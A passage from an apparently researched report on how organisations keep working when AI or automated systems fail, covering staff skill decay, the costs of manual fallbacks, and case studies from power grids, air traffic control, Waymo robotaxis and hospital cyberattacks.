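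Waiting until a failure to retrain people is risky, as Gan and Gan show with a calculation. Suppose staff need a skill level of 1, lose 10 percent of their skill each month without practice, and get no benefit from new training until four months after the failure begins. If their skill starts at 1, it will fall to 0.73 by the last month before the training takes effect. To keep it from falling below 1, they must start at about 1.37. They could start lower if doing the work by hand restored their skill, which it often would.

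### Whether rehearsals improve performance

The best evidence comes from medicine. Gan and Gan cite research in which simulation with repeated, focused practice taught specific clinical skills better than traditional training did. But performing well in a simulation doesn't guarantee better results for patients.

There is some evidence from a maternity unit in Bristol that rehearsal helps patients. Staff there began regular practice for births in which the baby's shoulder gets stuck, a rare emergency that requires quick action. Tim Draycott and colleagues reported in 2008 that the share of these babies who were injured fell from 9.3 percent before the training to 2.3 percent afterwards, though other improvements over those years could explain some or all of the fall. Researchers later tested a broader version of the training in a randomised trial across 12 Scottish maternity units and found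 no clear reduction in the number of babies in poor condition shortly after birth. The trial measured a different outcome, and a programme may also work less well when a hospital adopts it from outside than when enthusiasts run it themselves.

These studies concern medical emergencies, and comparable trials of rehearsing for AI failures seem to be lacking. Practice probably helps with a well-defined task, such as questioning a caller or deciding an urgent claim. An annual discussion exercise is less likely to improve anyone's skills much.

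Rehearsals can also expose faults, which makes them useful whether or not staff learn from them. If an office discovers in a drill that its staff can't log in to the old case software, it has found a problem to fix and doesn't need a trial to know that the drill was worthwhile.

### Habits of high-reliability organisations

Rehearsals tend to lapse when nothing has gone wrong for a while. Sagan disputed the work of Todd La Porte and colleagues on aircraft carriers and air traffic control. They used the term "high-reliability organisations" for those that run dangerous systems with very few accidents. In AIhub's *Robust human organizations* (2019), the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich describes five habits of such organisations, drawing on a 1999 review by Weick, Sutcliffe and Obstfeld.

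The first is a preoccupation with failure. People in these organisations study every mistake and near miss, and if they haven't seen one recently, they suspect that they aren't looking hard enough. Managers of a benefits office who thought this way would worry if staff went a month without correcting any of the AI system's decisions.

They also resist simple explanations by employing people with different backgrounds, rotating jobs and inviting challenges. A small group always tracks what the whole system is doing, which helps with the loss of awareness that slows people down when they take over. Teams practise dealing with surprises, including forming a new group at short notice to solve a problem that no procedure covers. Decisions go to whoever has the relevant expertise, so anyone can raise an alarm and halt operations.

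Dietterich came to this research through the case of the USS *Vincennes*, an American cruiser with the Aegis automated defence system, which shot down an Iranian airliner, killing everyone aboard. The US Navy responded by overhauling the training of Aegis crews and adopting many of these habits. Dietterich concludes that organisations shouldn't use AI where the people around it can't achieve high reliability. In 15 trials of face recognition, police in South Wales had 2,451 false alarms and found 234 wanted people. Officers at a public event have time to check each alarm, but an officer with a body camera doesn't have that time when facing someone who may be armed.

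The evidence for these habits is weaker than their reputation suggests. The researchers chose organisations with good safety records and described what they did, but less successful organisations may do many of the same things. Aircraft carriers also have large crews who train constantly, which most offices couldn't afford. Some of the habits are easier to adopt. Studying near misses takes a few hours a month, and letting any clerk pause the AI system causes little disruption if clerks rarely do so without good reason.

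### What a fallback costs

An office can rarely afford enough staff to replace an AI system completely. The example office has 50 staff and would need 200, working long days, to decide all 10,000 cases a day. At $60,000 a year each, the extra 150 would cost $9 million a year and have little to do on normal days.

Meeting the minimum service level is much cheaper. The office that cut its staff to 25 needs five more people, at a total of $300,000 a year, to decide all 1,500 urgent cases a day during a failure. Suppose each urgent case left waiting does $2,000 of harm. Without the extra staff, a day without AI leaves 250 urgent cases waiting and does $500,000 of harm, so hiring them is worth the cost if the office expects more than 0.6 days of failure a year. A single three-hour outage a year, or 0.375 of an eight-hour day, wouldn't justify hiring them. But if there is also a one-in-ten chance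 each year of losing the supplier for 20 days, the expected failure time rises by two days a year and the expected harm by $1 million. When the AI system is working, the extra staff can check samples of its decisions.

The answer therefore depends mostly on the chance of a rare, long failure, which an organisation can seldom estimate from its own records. Gan and Gan note that an organisation can set a minimum standard for staff skill without estimating that chance. They estimate what such a standard would cost by simulating organisations that pair an automated checker with human checkers. With the weakest of three automated checkers, the organisation detects 86.8 percent of errors while the checker works and 75.0 percent when it first fails. With the strongest, it detects 99.3 percent while the checker works but only 21.5 percent when it first fails, because staff have stopped practising,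 as the practice isn't worth its cost. Requiring this organisation to keep enough staff skill to detect half of all errors at any time would raise its costs by about 15 percent.

In the simulation, this neglect of practice is rational for an organisation that bears all the harm from its mistakes. Many organisations bear only part of that harm. When a benefits office pays someone late, the claimant bears most of it. With the middle checker, an organisation that bears only 30 percent of the harm detects 23 percent of errors when the checker first fails, compared with 50 percent for one that bears all of it.

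Simpler software is often a better fallback than more people when most cases are alike. If fixed rules could close 3,200 of the 8,000 cases that the AI system normally closes each day, the number left waiting each day would fall from 7,500 to 4,300. Closing those 3,200 cases by hand would take 64 more staff working long days and cost about $3.8 million a year. But someone has to keep the rules up to date. If benefit rates rise in April and nobody updates the fallback software, it will pay thousands of people the wrong amount when it takes over in June.

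A reduced service may be cheaper still. The office could automatically renew existing benefits at last month's rate, postpone reviews, and correct any errors later. Staff can also become more cautious and hold back doubtful cases. In Gan and Gan's simulation, when the checker first fails, the organisation with the strongest checker detects 21.5 percent of errors if its staff accept false alarms on 5 percent of sound cases, and 50.6 percent if they accept them on 20 percent. The added caution needs no extra skill, but it makes more people wait for a decision they should have had at once.

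People may also make more mistakes than the AI system. Suppose the system gets 2 percent of cases wrong and staff get 6 percent wrong. During an outage, that difference matters little, because the alternative to a decision by staff is no decision. If staff decided 1,500 urgent cases, they would get about 90 wrong, and the other 1,410 families would get the right answer that day. The service should wait when a wrong decision does more harm than a delay, as it might with a non-urgent change to someone's medication.

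Practice without AI is harder to defend on these figures, because the AI system is available. If staff decide 400 extra cases a day by hand, they will make about 16 more mistakes than the AI system would. The office can avoid most of these by having the AI system check each staff decision before the letter goes out.

### Why an organisation without a fallback hesitates to switch AI off

Suppose a supervisor in the office with 50 staff suspects that the AI system is wrongly refusing 5 percent of the 8,000 cases it closes each day. If each of those 400 wrong refusals does $500 of harm, a real fault costs $200,000 a day. Stopping the system for a day to investigate delays 7,500 cases that aren't urgent, which costs $30,000 at $4 each. The supervisor should therefore stop the system if the chance of a real fault is above 15 percent.

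The office with 25 staff would have to be much more reluctant to switch its AI system off. The same fault in its system, which closes 9,000 cases, would cost $225,000 a day, but switching the system off would leave 250 urgent cases waiting, at a cost of $500,000. Even if the supervisor were certain of the fault, leaving the system on would do less harm that day. The office's mistake was cutting its staff earlier. Its employees might also become less willing to look for faults that they couldn't act on without doing more harm.

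*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) makes a similar point about much more powerful AI. An organisation may keep the authority to stop an AI system but have no workable alternative to it, and tested fallbacks make stopping it less disruptive.

The Pentagon's removal of Claude is a practical example, although the cause was a contract dispute rather than a malfunction. Until early 2026, Claude was the only AI model the Pentagon had authorised for classified work. Emil Michael, the department's head of research and engineering, told Fortune (2026) that discovering this dependence was "a whoa moment for the whole leadership". After talks with Anthropic failed, President Trump ordered the government to stop using the company's products and gave the Pentagon six months to phase them out.

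Within days, the Pentagon allowed units to apply to keep using the products for critical national security work where "no viable alternative exists", according to *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says* (Alper, 2026). Later in March, Air Force Times (2026) reported that some staff were delaying the change and others were doing Claude's former tasks by hand in Excel. A contractor's chief executive estimated that certifying a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months. Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* observed that changing the model would take minutes, but retraining the people who relied on it would take much longer.

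The Pentagon moved faster than the contractor had predicted, but it missed its original deadline of the end of August. Michael said on 10 September that about 90 percent of the classified work had moved to other models (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Citing the BBC, 정 (2026) reported in *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* that the department had stopped using Claude by early October.

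The lack of a fallback caused only part of this delay. Some staff thought Claude was better than the alternatives, and others expected the two sides to settle. Staff might also have moved faster if Claude had been giving dangerous answers. But a unit that needed an exemption because it had no alternative would have had the same problem if Claude had malfunctioned, with much less than six months to solve it.

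Michael told reporters that relying on a single model had been a mistake whatever the merits of the dispute, and the Pentagon now uses several. This protects it against losing one supplier, but its staff may still be unable to work without any AI. One official told Vincent that team members may not bring in work they haven't run through AI at least once. The official wants them to learn to use the technology, but under that rule nobody will find out what the team can still do without it.

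## Failures and fallbacks in power, air traffic and road transport

Power grids and air traffic control can mostly still run without AI, because their operators have so far used it for forecasts and advice, but robotaxis can't, because AI does the driving. Most well-documented failures in these fields involved ordinary software or equipment, but AI systems need the same kinds of backup and staff support.

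### How much control AI has today

Grid operators mainly use machine learning to predict demand and the output of wind and solar farms. Britain's system operator, for example, gets solar forecasts from a model that the nonprofit Open Climate Fix trained on satellite images of clouds. Control room engineers use such forecasts to decide how much generating capacity to keep in reserve. If a forecast of solar output is 1,000 megawatts too high, the reserve should cover the gap. The risk of a power cut grows if operators trust the forecasts so much that they keep a smaller reserve. The devices that disconnect a faulty line within a fraction of a second follow fixed rules and don't need AI.

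Human controllers still direct air traffic. Eurocontrol's centre in Maastricht has used machine learning to predict the routes flights will actually take. NATS, the company that runs most British air traffic control, has tested software at Heathrow that uses camera images to alert controllers when a landing aircraft has left the runway. An error in either system would mislead a controller, who could still check the radar or ask the pilot.

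The AI in a robotaxi steers, brakes and decides when to cross a junction. When a Waymo car's AI is uncertain what to do, it requests advice from a remote team, but the team doesn't take over the driving (Axios, *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies*, 2025). If the advice doesn't come or doesn't help, someone has to go to the car and move it.

### The alarm software that stopped before the 2003 blackout

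On 14 August 2003, about 50 million people in the north-eastern United States, the Midwest and Ontario lost power. A joint US–Canadian task force reported in 2004 that the trouble began at FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility. Its operators relied on software that did not use AI to sound an alarm when a power line failed. Soon after 2:14 p.m. the software stopped working without warning, and the operators took the lack of alarms to mean that nothing was wrong.

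FirstEnergy's backup server didn't help. When the main server failed at 2:41, its programs moved automatically to the backup, but the alarm program was still frozen, and the backup failed 13 minutes later. Computer staff restarted the main server at 3:08 and saw that every program was running, so they believed they had fixed the problem. They didn't ask the operators whether the alarms worked. A test alarm every few minutes would have revealed the fault, which a heartbeat signal might also have missed because it shows only that a program is running.

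Between 3:05 and 3:42, three high-voltage lines sagged into trees that FirstEnergy had let grow too tall, and each line shut down. A neighbouring utility and some of FirstEnergy's own power stations phoned to report signs of trouble, but the operators saw nothing unusual on their screens and discounted the calls. The regional coordinator could have warned the operators, but one of its analysts had turned off the automatic updates of its monitoring software to fix a fault and forgotten to turn them back on.

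At about 3:42, a FirstEnergy operator realised that the alarms had stopped. They had been out for nearly an hour and a half. The task force concluded that cutting off about 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron, only about 2 percent of the demand that eventually lost power, could have prevented the wider blackout if it had happened before another major line failed at 4:06. The late discovery left operators 24 minutes to understand the situation and decide whether to make such a drastic cut. After 4:06, the blackout spread in about seven minutes. Parts of the United States waited up to four days for power.

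General Electric, which supplied the alarm software, later traced the fault to two processes that could change the same data at the same time. One of its managers told the news site SecurityFocus in 2004 that the software had run for more than three million hours without triggering the bug. By the 3/n rule, that record supports a rate of at most one failure per million hours. But 100 control rooms together run for nearly 900,000 hours a year, so at that rate the bug could occur in one of them about once a year.

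Besides the alarm failure, the task force blamed poor tree-trimming, inadequate training, and FirstEnergy's failure to understand how vulnerable its system was. The United States has since made its grid reliability standards mandatory, and one of them requires control rooms to have a separate monitor that warns operators when the alarm software fails.

### How Ukrainian crews restored power by hand

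Ukrainian electricity companies recovered from a cyberattack within hours because their crews could work without computers. On 23 December 2015, hackers took over the control systems of three regional companies and cut off about 225,000 customers. The SANS Institute, which trains cyber-security specialists, and the North American electricity industry's information-sharing centre published an analysis in 2016. The attack and recovery they describe did not involve AI.

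The hackers had got in months earlier through infected email attachments and stolen passwords. On the day of the attack, staff at one company watched a cursor move across the screen and open circuit breakers, and couldn't regain control. The hackers also attacked the fallbacks. They disabled the devices that carried commands to substations, wiped computers, interfered with backup power supplies at control centres, and flooded a call centre with calls so that customers couldn't report that their power was off. Calculations of how often a main system and its backup fail together usually assume that failures are accidental, but an attacker can choose to disable both.

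Crews drove to the substations and closed the breakers by hand, and customers had power again within about six hours. This fallback didn't depend on the computer network, but it did require enough crews within driving distance who knew the order in which to reconnect the lines. Utilities that have automated their substations and cut their field staff might take much longer to restore power.

Running the network by hand was a temporary solution. Two months later, a US government team that had interviewed staff at the companies reported that the companies were still operating under constraints. If an AI system that ran part of a grid were out of use for that long, the operator would need crews who could restore the supply in one evening and enough people to staff every shift for months.

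### The flight plan that stopped British air traffic systems

On 28 August 2023, a public holiday and one of the busiest travel days of the year, a single flight plan stopped the ordinary software that prepares flight data for British air traffic controllers. The backup took over at once and failed in the same way. The Civil Aviation Authority (CAA) appointed an independent panel, whose *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc's Flight Planning System Failure* (2024) explains how this happened.

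The software takes each plan, finds where the aircraft will enter and leave British airspace, and passes that part of the route to the controllers. The plan was for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris. A European system had added waypoints to it, and the British software would accept an exit point only if it also appeared in the airline's original plan. It rejected two points for that reason and then tried DVL, the code for Deauville in France. DVL was in the original plan, but there it meant Devil's Lake in North Dakota. The software therefore calculated that the aircraft would leave British airspace long before entering it. It then shut down, as its designers had intended when data looked corrupt, so that controllers wouldn't receive false information.

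The backup received the same plan and shut down too, leaving both systems out of action about 20 seconds after the plan arrived. They had separate rooms, power supplies and data feeds but identical hardware and software. NATS told the panel that the backup was mainly meant for hardware failures. NATS does use different software in the backups for its most safety-critical systems, such as radar and radio.

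The software, which NATS introduced in 2018, had processed more than 15 million plans without meeting this combination of waypoints. By the 3/n rule, that record supports a failure rate of at most one in five million plans. NATS was processing about three million plans a year, so a failure every 20 months would have been consistent with the record. Both NATS and the supplier, Frequentis Comsoft, said that testing could not reasonably have found the problem. But NATS's specification had required the software to cope with duplicate codes, and the supplier had missed this when writing the program. A test written from that requirement would have been much more likely to find the fault than another million ordinary plans.

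Without the software, staff could enter about 60 plans an hour by hand, compared with about 800 in a typical busy hour. They had seven terminals, normally used to correct the few plans that the software rejected. NATS's centre in Scotland also had terminals, but its staff had not been trained to enter whole plans.

Controllers had four hours of stored data, which became less accurate as aircraft changed speed or route. Staff therefore used the terminals mainly to update flights already in the air. At 11:00 NATS limited traffic to 360 flights an hour, and by 13:00 the limit was 30. Grounding aircraft kept people safe, and the panel found no safety incidents resulting directly from the failure. But the groundings disrupted the journeys of more than 700,000 people and probably cost between £75 million and £100 million.

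Restarting the software didn't work. The message system that supplied the plans removed each one from its queue only after the software had processed it, so it resent the plan that had caused the failure every time engineers reconnected the software. The engineer who could carry out a full restart was on call at home and took an hour and a half to arrive. NATS waited more than three hours to contact its most expert engineer and more than four to contact the supplier, which estimates that it found the solution within 30 minutes. Automatic processing resumed at 14:27, nearly six hours after the failure, and NATS lifted the last restrictions at 18:03.

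An earlier call to the supplier might have prevented most of the disruption. The software was working again an hour and 48 minutes after NATS's first call. If NATS had made that call at 09:06, when it first contacted the engineer at home, and the repair had taken as long, the software would have been working just before the flight restrictions began. But the supplier might have needed longer, because NATS's engineers had already ruled out several causes by the time they called. Organisations that buy AI services usually can't inspect or repair the model themselves, so they have even more reason to know how to reach the supplier's engineers quickly.

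NATS has since added filters to stop similar plans from reaching the software. It told the panel that about 200 more staff could provide 80 percent of the software's capacity by entering plans by hand, for £10.75 million a year, but would make too many errors. Even without those errors, the extra staff would pay for themselves only if they prevented a failure this expensive every seven to nine years. The panel agreed that hiring them wasn't justified. Some regional airports had first heard of the failure from BBC News, and the panel recommended warning airlines and airports sooner. It also recommended rehearsing with them and having more skilled engineers on site in busy periods.

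The panel also thought the system should have been able to set aside a flight plan that had stopped the main software instead of giving it to the backup. The same precaution would suit an AI system whose backup runs the same model. If a document crashes the main copy, a person should review the document while the backup continues with the rest. NATS doesn't expect to replace its flight-planning system until 2030, and the panel expects the staff who know how to maintain it to have retired by then.

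### The US ground stop of November 2026

A fault spread through the US communications network that carries radar and radio signals. The aviation regulator, the FAA, halted departures nationwide at about 3:30 p.m. Eastern time on 13 November 2026 and let them resume at 8:15 p.m. Halldale's *FAA Statement on Nationwide Ground Stop* (2026) reports that 17 of the 22 centres that direct high-altitude traffic had trouble with radar and communications. Some channels kept working, and all of the roughly 3,500 aircraft in the air landed safely. The Straits Times' *L3Harris blames router incompatibility in US ground stop* (2026) reports that the outage disrupted more than 18,000 flights and 1.5 million passengers over three days.

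Nobody has linked the failure to AI, and the FAA found no sign of a cyber-attack. The FAA's head, Bryan Bedford, told Congress on 1 December that the trouble began when a technician installed a new router in Arkansas on a flawed fibre-optic line. According to MPR News' *FAA leader says ground stop caused by bad installation of new router* (2026), technicians had tried and failed to install it on 21 October, and on 13 November one of them "forced it through" despite continuing problems. Bedford said this set off a cascade on a backup copper line, which flooded the network with messages and made both primary and backup lines unreliable at the centres.

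The companies disagree about the cause. L3Harris (2026), the contractor that runs the network, blames an incompatibility between two types of router and says a recent change from copper to fibre made it worse. Hewlett Packard Enterprise, whose subsidiary made the new device, says the device wasn't a router and worked as configured. The transport department has asked its inspector general to investigate L3Harris, according to ABC News' *Transportation Secretary to reveal cause of nationwide ground stop to Senators* (2026).

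If Bedford is right, the backup line helped the fault to spread, which is the kind of danger Perrow warned about. The FAA has turned off the broadcast function on the routers where the trouble began and on about 60 similar ones. L3Harris has asked the manufacturer to change the software. A simpler precaution would be to require technicians to undo any installation that fails its checks and try again at a quiet hour.

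### Waymo cars in the San Francisco power cut

Cars driven by Waymo's AI blocked streets in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, after a substation fire cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses, nearly a third of the local utility's customers in the city, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go. By the company's count, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a spike in requests created a backlog, and some cars waited at junctions for an answer. The count includes only successful crossings, so it doesn't show how often the cars got stuck.

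Data Waymo gave the state regulator show 1,593 stoppages. According to The Voice of San Francisco, just over 800 cars entered the blackout area between noon and 11 p.m., so they averaged about two stoppages each. Waymo had about 70 remote assistants, in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines.

On average, 70 assistants should have been enough. A one-minute check for each of the 7,000 crossings would have taken about 117 hours in total, and 70 people could have supplied 770 hours between noon and 11 p.m. Many requests must therefore have come at once or taken much longer than a minute, or many of the assistants must have been off duty or helping cars in other cities.

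A shared team of assistants works well when cars need help at different times. Suppose each of 800 cars needs help 1 percent of the time, independently of the others. On average eight need it at once, and rarely more than 20, so 70 assistants seem more than enough. But if a power cut makes 200 cars request help at once, and each request takes two minutes, the last 60 cars wait four minutes for an assistant. Meanwhile they may block other robotaxis, which then request help too.

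The same surge slowed Waymo's emergency hotline, which police and firefighters use when a car is in the way. The city's emergency department called it 31 times and once spent 53 minutes on hold, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) says people had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. At least three cars hindered emergency services, delaying an ambulance by 40 minutes and obstructing firefighters at two fires, including the one at the substation. In January, Waymo had told the regulator only that such obstruction happened in a "small number of instances", according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026).

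Waymo eventually suspended the service and told its cars to pull over, then returned them to their depots in groups. It resumed service the next day. Philip Koopman, an engineer who specialises in self-driving car safety, told Fortune (2025) that the problem was operational management, not a fault in the cars' software. However, the software also determined when a car asked for help and where it waited. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, questions whether a car that pauses in a traffic lane has reached what the industry calls a "minimal risk condition". He wants the industry's standard to set a minimum for what counts as one.

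### What Waymo changed, and the stoppages of 2026

Waymo can now tell its whole fleet about a regional power cut. In ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026), a company manager says that cars at dark signals then don't need to contact remote staff. This removes the largest known source of the surge, but also a human check that the company says it introduced out of caution when its service was new. The cars rarely meet these conditions, so Waymo needs good evidence that they cross dark junctions safely without the check.

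Waymo also told the city that it had given hotline staff more training and introduced a way to deal with the most urgent problems first. But at a hearing in March it wouldn't say how many remote workers it has for each car, how long stalled cars had blocked traffic, or when it would have more staff. Without those figures, the city can't tell whether Waymo could cope with another surge.

An instruction about dark signals can't help with every kind of surge. On 4 July 2026, dozens of Waymo cars got stuck in heavy traffic after a fireworks display in San Francisco. ABC7 News reports that some ran out of power and needed towing, though nobody was hurt. On 18 November, several cars blocked traffic on flooded streets during a storm, and Waymo paused its service in the city, according to Campbell (2026), in *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*. This time, the company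 said, it had followed the forecast and reduced its fleet beforehand (The Machine Record, *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*). The smaller fleet limited how many cars could need help at once.

At least 100 of Baidu's Apollo Go robotaxis stopped in the road in Wuhan, China, on 31 March, and police blamed a "system failure", according to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026). Caixin Global's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026) says the suspected failure triggered safety stops and that there were minor collisions but no injuries. The problem appears to have started inside the robotaxi system, but the public explanation doesn't establish whether the driving AI, the network or some other software failed.

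City News Service's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Paralyzed in Wuhan, Stranding Passengers* reports that one passenger spent nearly two hours in a car on a ring road while lorries sped past on both sides. The car's emergency call system didn't connect him to anyone, and he finally reached customer service on another number. When a whole fleet stops at once, nobody may be free to answer passengers' calls.

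### Comparing the cases

| Case | Type of failure | Was the backup independent? | Manual capacity | Time to recover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ohio, 2003 (no AI) | Silent failure of alarm software | No: the frozen program moved to the backup server | Operators learned of the fault too late to cut demand | Up to four days for power in parts of the US |
| Ukraine, 2015 (no AI) | Cyber-attack that opened circuit breakers | Yes for switching by hand | Crews reconnected about 225,000 customers | About six hours for power, months for normal operation |
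| Britain, 2023 (no AI) | Outage after one flight plan | No: both systems ran the same software | About 60 plans an hour instead of 800 | Nearly six hours for the software, nine and a half for all flights |
| US ground stop, 2026 (no known link to AI) | Unstable radar and radio links | No: the flood of messages reached both sets of lines | Controllers landed about 3,500 aircraft using the links that still worked | Under five hours for departures, three days for airlines |
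| San Francisco, 2025 (AI drove the cars) | Cars stopped while waiting for remote help | No: the surge also slowed the emergency hotline | About 70 remote assistants, and crews to move cars | Service resumed the next day |

These cases can't show how often independent backups work, because a backup that works rarely leads to an inquiry. They suggest that an operator should plan how to reduce its workload as well as how to replace the failed system. NATS and the FAA already had procedures for keeping aircraft on the ground. Waymo could also take cars off the road, but in December it did so only after many were stuck.

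A robotaxi company could work out in advance how many cars to withdraw when a storm or power cut begins. In the example of the shared team, 70 assistants who spend two minutes on each request can start helping 210 cars within four minutes, even if all 210 ask at once. If four minutes is the longest acceptable wait, a company with 800 cars in the area would have to withdraw about 590 of them or have more assistants ready.

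## Failures and fallbacks in hospitals, benefits offices and emergency services

A robotaxi company can take its cars off the road when it can't support them, but an ambulance service has to keep answering the phone because its callers have no other number to try. People can't take a refused benefits claim to a rival office either.

Failures in public services can also be harder to see than failures in power or transport. Everyone in a city notices a blackout, but people whose benefits are miscalculated each get a letter that looks like any other, and may assume that the mistake is their own. The best-documented failures in hospitals, benefits offices and ambulance control rooms involved ordinary software, but they show what staff and the public would need if AI did the same work.

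### How a hospital works on paper

ONC's *Contingency Planning* (2025), a checklist from the US government's health-technology office, sets out what a hospital should do when it loses its electronic records. First, somebody has to declare the system down. A written policy should specify who takes charge, and each ward needs a paper copy. Word has to spread without using the hospital's network, such as through a chain of mobile phone calls.

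Staff then open a read-only copy of the records, which the hospital should ideally update every hour, and print what they need. New patients get temporary record numbers. Doctors order drugs, blood tests and scans on paper forms, and each ward should hold enough forms for at least eight hours. A large hospital should also have a second site that can run the whole record system, and should ideally start it within the first two hours.

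When the system returns, staff enter the paper orders, scan the remaining documents and match each temporary number to the right patient. Doctors and nurses interviewed for *Understanding Antecedents of Nurses' and Physicians' Workaround Behavior Regarding Hospital Information Systems* described doing this re-entry after their regular shifts. Staff also have to restart the links between systems in the right order, or a test result on its way from the laboratory could disappear without warning. ONC warns that many hospitals probably employ people who don't know how to work on paper, and recommends an unannounced drill at least once a year.

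A cyber-attack can last far longer than eight hours and can disable the backup copy too. On 13 October 2021, ransomware locked every computer at Hillel Yaffe, a 546-bed Israeli hospital. *When all computers shut down* (Abbou, Kessel and colleagues, 2024) describes how the hospital's staff coped. They labelled blood samples by hand, carried them to the laboratory and got the results by phone. They photographed scans with smartphones so that radiologists could assess them. Two midwives checked the handwritten label on each newborn. The outpatient clinics had lost their appointment lists, so they treated whoever arrived.

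Over the next eight weeks the hospital averaged 143 operations a week, compared with 243 in the same weeks of 2019. The numbers of births and heart catheterisations barely changed. Working on paper therefore seems to have been good enough for care that couldn't wait, while the hospital postponed other operations or sent patients elsewhere. The comparison is rough because the pandemic came between the two periods, and it doesn't show how the patients fared.

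Hillel Yaffe also depended on neighbouring hospitals. News programmes asked people to use other emergency departments, and ambulances took patients there. *Ransomware Attack Associated With Disruptions at Adjacent Emergency Departments in the US* reports that when attackers hit one American hospital group, stroke alerts at neighbouring emergency departments rose from 59 to 103, and confirmed strokes from 22 to 47. Patients there didn't wait longer for a brain scan, so the neighbours coped with at least this part of the extra work. They could do this because their own computers still worked. If every hospital in a region rented the same AI triage tool, they might all lose it at the same time.

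### The attack on Ireland's health service

The Irish attack put a whole country's public hospitals in this position. In March 2021 an employee of the Health Service Executive (HSE), which runs Ireland's public healthcare, opened a malicious spreadsheet. The attackers spent eight weeks moving through the network before they began encrypting files on 14 May. The HSE switched off all its computer systems to contain the damage, so staff also lost the systems that the attackers hadn't reached. PwC's *Conti cyber attack on the HSE* (2021), a review commissioned by the HSE's board, reports that managers estimated 80 percent of the systems had been encrypted.

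That day, 31 of the 54 acute hospitals announced they were cancelling at least some services. Flavin, O'Toole and colleagues (2022) explain in *A National Cyberattack Affecting Radiation Therapy* that radiotherapy was the worst affected. A radiotherapy machine needs software to send it each patient's treatment plan, so treatment stopped at all five public centres, interrupting the care of 513 patients. Staff didn't know who those patients were or how to reach them, because the lists and phone numbers were on the same computers as the plans.

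The centres appealed through the national media for patients to call. Staff built new lists from the calls, asked patients how many sessions they had already had, phoned family doctors, and searched confidential waste bins for discarded notes. Private hospitals took urgent cases but had to scan each patient again and draw up a new plan. All five centres were treating patients again by 30 May. Among patients with cancers for which delay is known to be harmful, treatment gaps ranged from 1 to 17 working days. The centres then treated people six days a week and gave some of them extra doses to compensate.

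Chemotherapy continued almost normally because Ireland hadn't yet introduced electronic prescribing for it nationally. PwC found more generally that services using paper records were arguably the best equipped to keep going. It still recommended modernising those services, since hospitals benefit from electronic records every day and rarely lose access to them. Flavin and colleagues suggest keeping the details of everyone currently on treatment on a separate computer, a cheap precaution that preserves those benefits. With that list, the centres could have phoned their patients on the first morning.

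The HSE had plans for pandemics, storms and terrorist attacks, all based on the assumption that its computers would work. It had no plan for losing them all and no list of which systems to restore first, so its technicians couldn't start with the most urgent. The attackers released a decryption key after six days, and recovery would probably have taken considerably longer without it. Even with the key, only about half of the applications were back after a month, and the work continued until late September.

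For *A resilient workforce* (2023), Moore, Khurshid and colleagues held group interviews with 36 health workers. Many staff had never recorded anything on paper, and more experienced colleagues had to train them. Some radiotherapy doctors reconstructed very high-dose treatments from memory. One participant had worked more than 16 hours a day and still woke at four in the morning worrying about the decisions they had made. The interviews took place a few months after the attack, with volunteers from the services it had hit hardest, so their experiences may not be typical. But they suggest that a hospital shouldn't count on staff to improvise like this for months.

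It is hard to establish how many patients such attacks harm. Straw, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling Patient-Level Harms and At-Risk Clinical Groups During Hospital Cyberattacks*, collected 316 examples of harm, more than half from Reddit posts and the rest from 59 studies. These examples can't be used to calculate a rate of harm, but they suggest two groups that a hospital should protect first. One is people with strokes, cardiac arrests or major injuries, for whom minutes or hours matter. The other is people whose care depends heavily on computers and who can deteriorate quickly, such as patients with cancer or diabetes.

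### What AI adds to a hospital's risks

A hospital that loses only an AI tool is much better off than the Irish hospitals were, because its records still work. If an AI scribe stops, the doctor can type the notes. But a clinic that has shortened its appointments because the scribe saves time will be running late by mid-morning, and that could continue for weeks if someone orders it to stop using the scribe. In June 2025, Sky News reported that NHS England had warned hospitals and GPs to stop using scribes that didn't meet its standards, although many clinicians were already using them.

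An AI scribe that keeps running but invents text can do more harm than one that stops. *Careless Whisper* (Koenecke et al., 2024) tested Whisper, OpenAI's speech-to-text model, and found that about 1 percent of its transcripts contained phrases or whole sentences that nobody had said. This happened more often with speakers who had aphasia, a language disorder often caused by strokes. The tests date from 2023, and newer models are probably better. But the Associated Press reported in 2024 that one company with a medical scribe based on Whisper deleted the original recordings, so doctors could check the notes only against their own memory.

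The main danger with triage software is that it will rank a patient too low. Nurses will know if the software stops and can go back to judging urgency themselves, but they may not notice when it wrongly gives someone a low score, and that patient waits. Epic's first sepsis model similarly raised no alert for two-thirds of the patients who had sepsis. A hospital could limit the harm by having a nurse reassess anyone who has waited more than an hour, whatever their score.

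Using AI to read medical images can leave a clinic short of staff if the software fails. In Google's breast-screening experiment, replacing one of the two human readers with AI cut human readings by an estimated 46 percent. A clinic that did this and then lost the software would need its staff to do about 85 percent more readings (1/0.54 = 1.85). Screening can wait a few days, but after a month, a clinic that had let readers go would have a long queue of women waiting for results.

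The ONC's *SAFER Guides* (2025) now include advice on AI in the guide to organisational responsibilities, which is separate from the contingency checklist in the same series. The checklist covers what to do when staff can't open records. A hospital that followed only the checklist would be well prepared for an outage, but it would still need its own procedure for withdrawing an AI tool that was running but giving wrong results.

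### Robodebt

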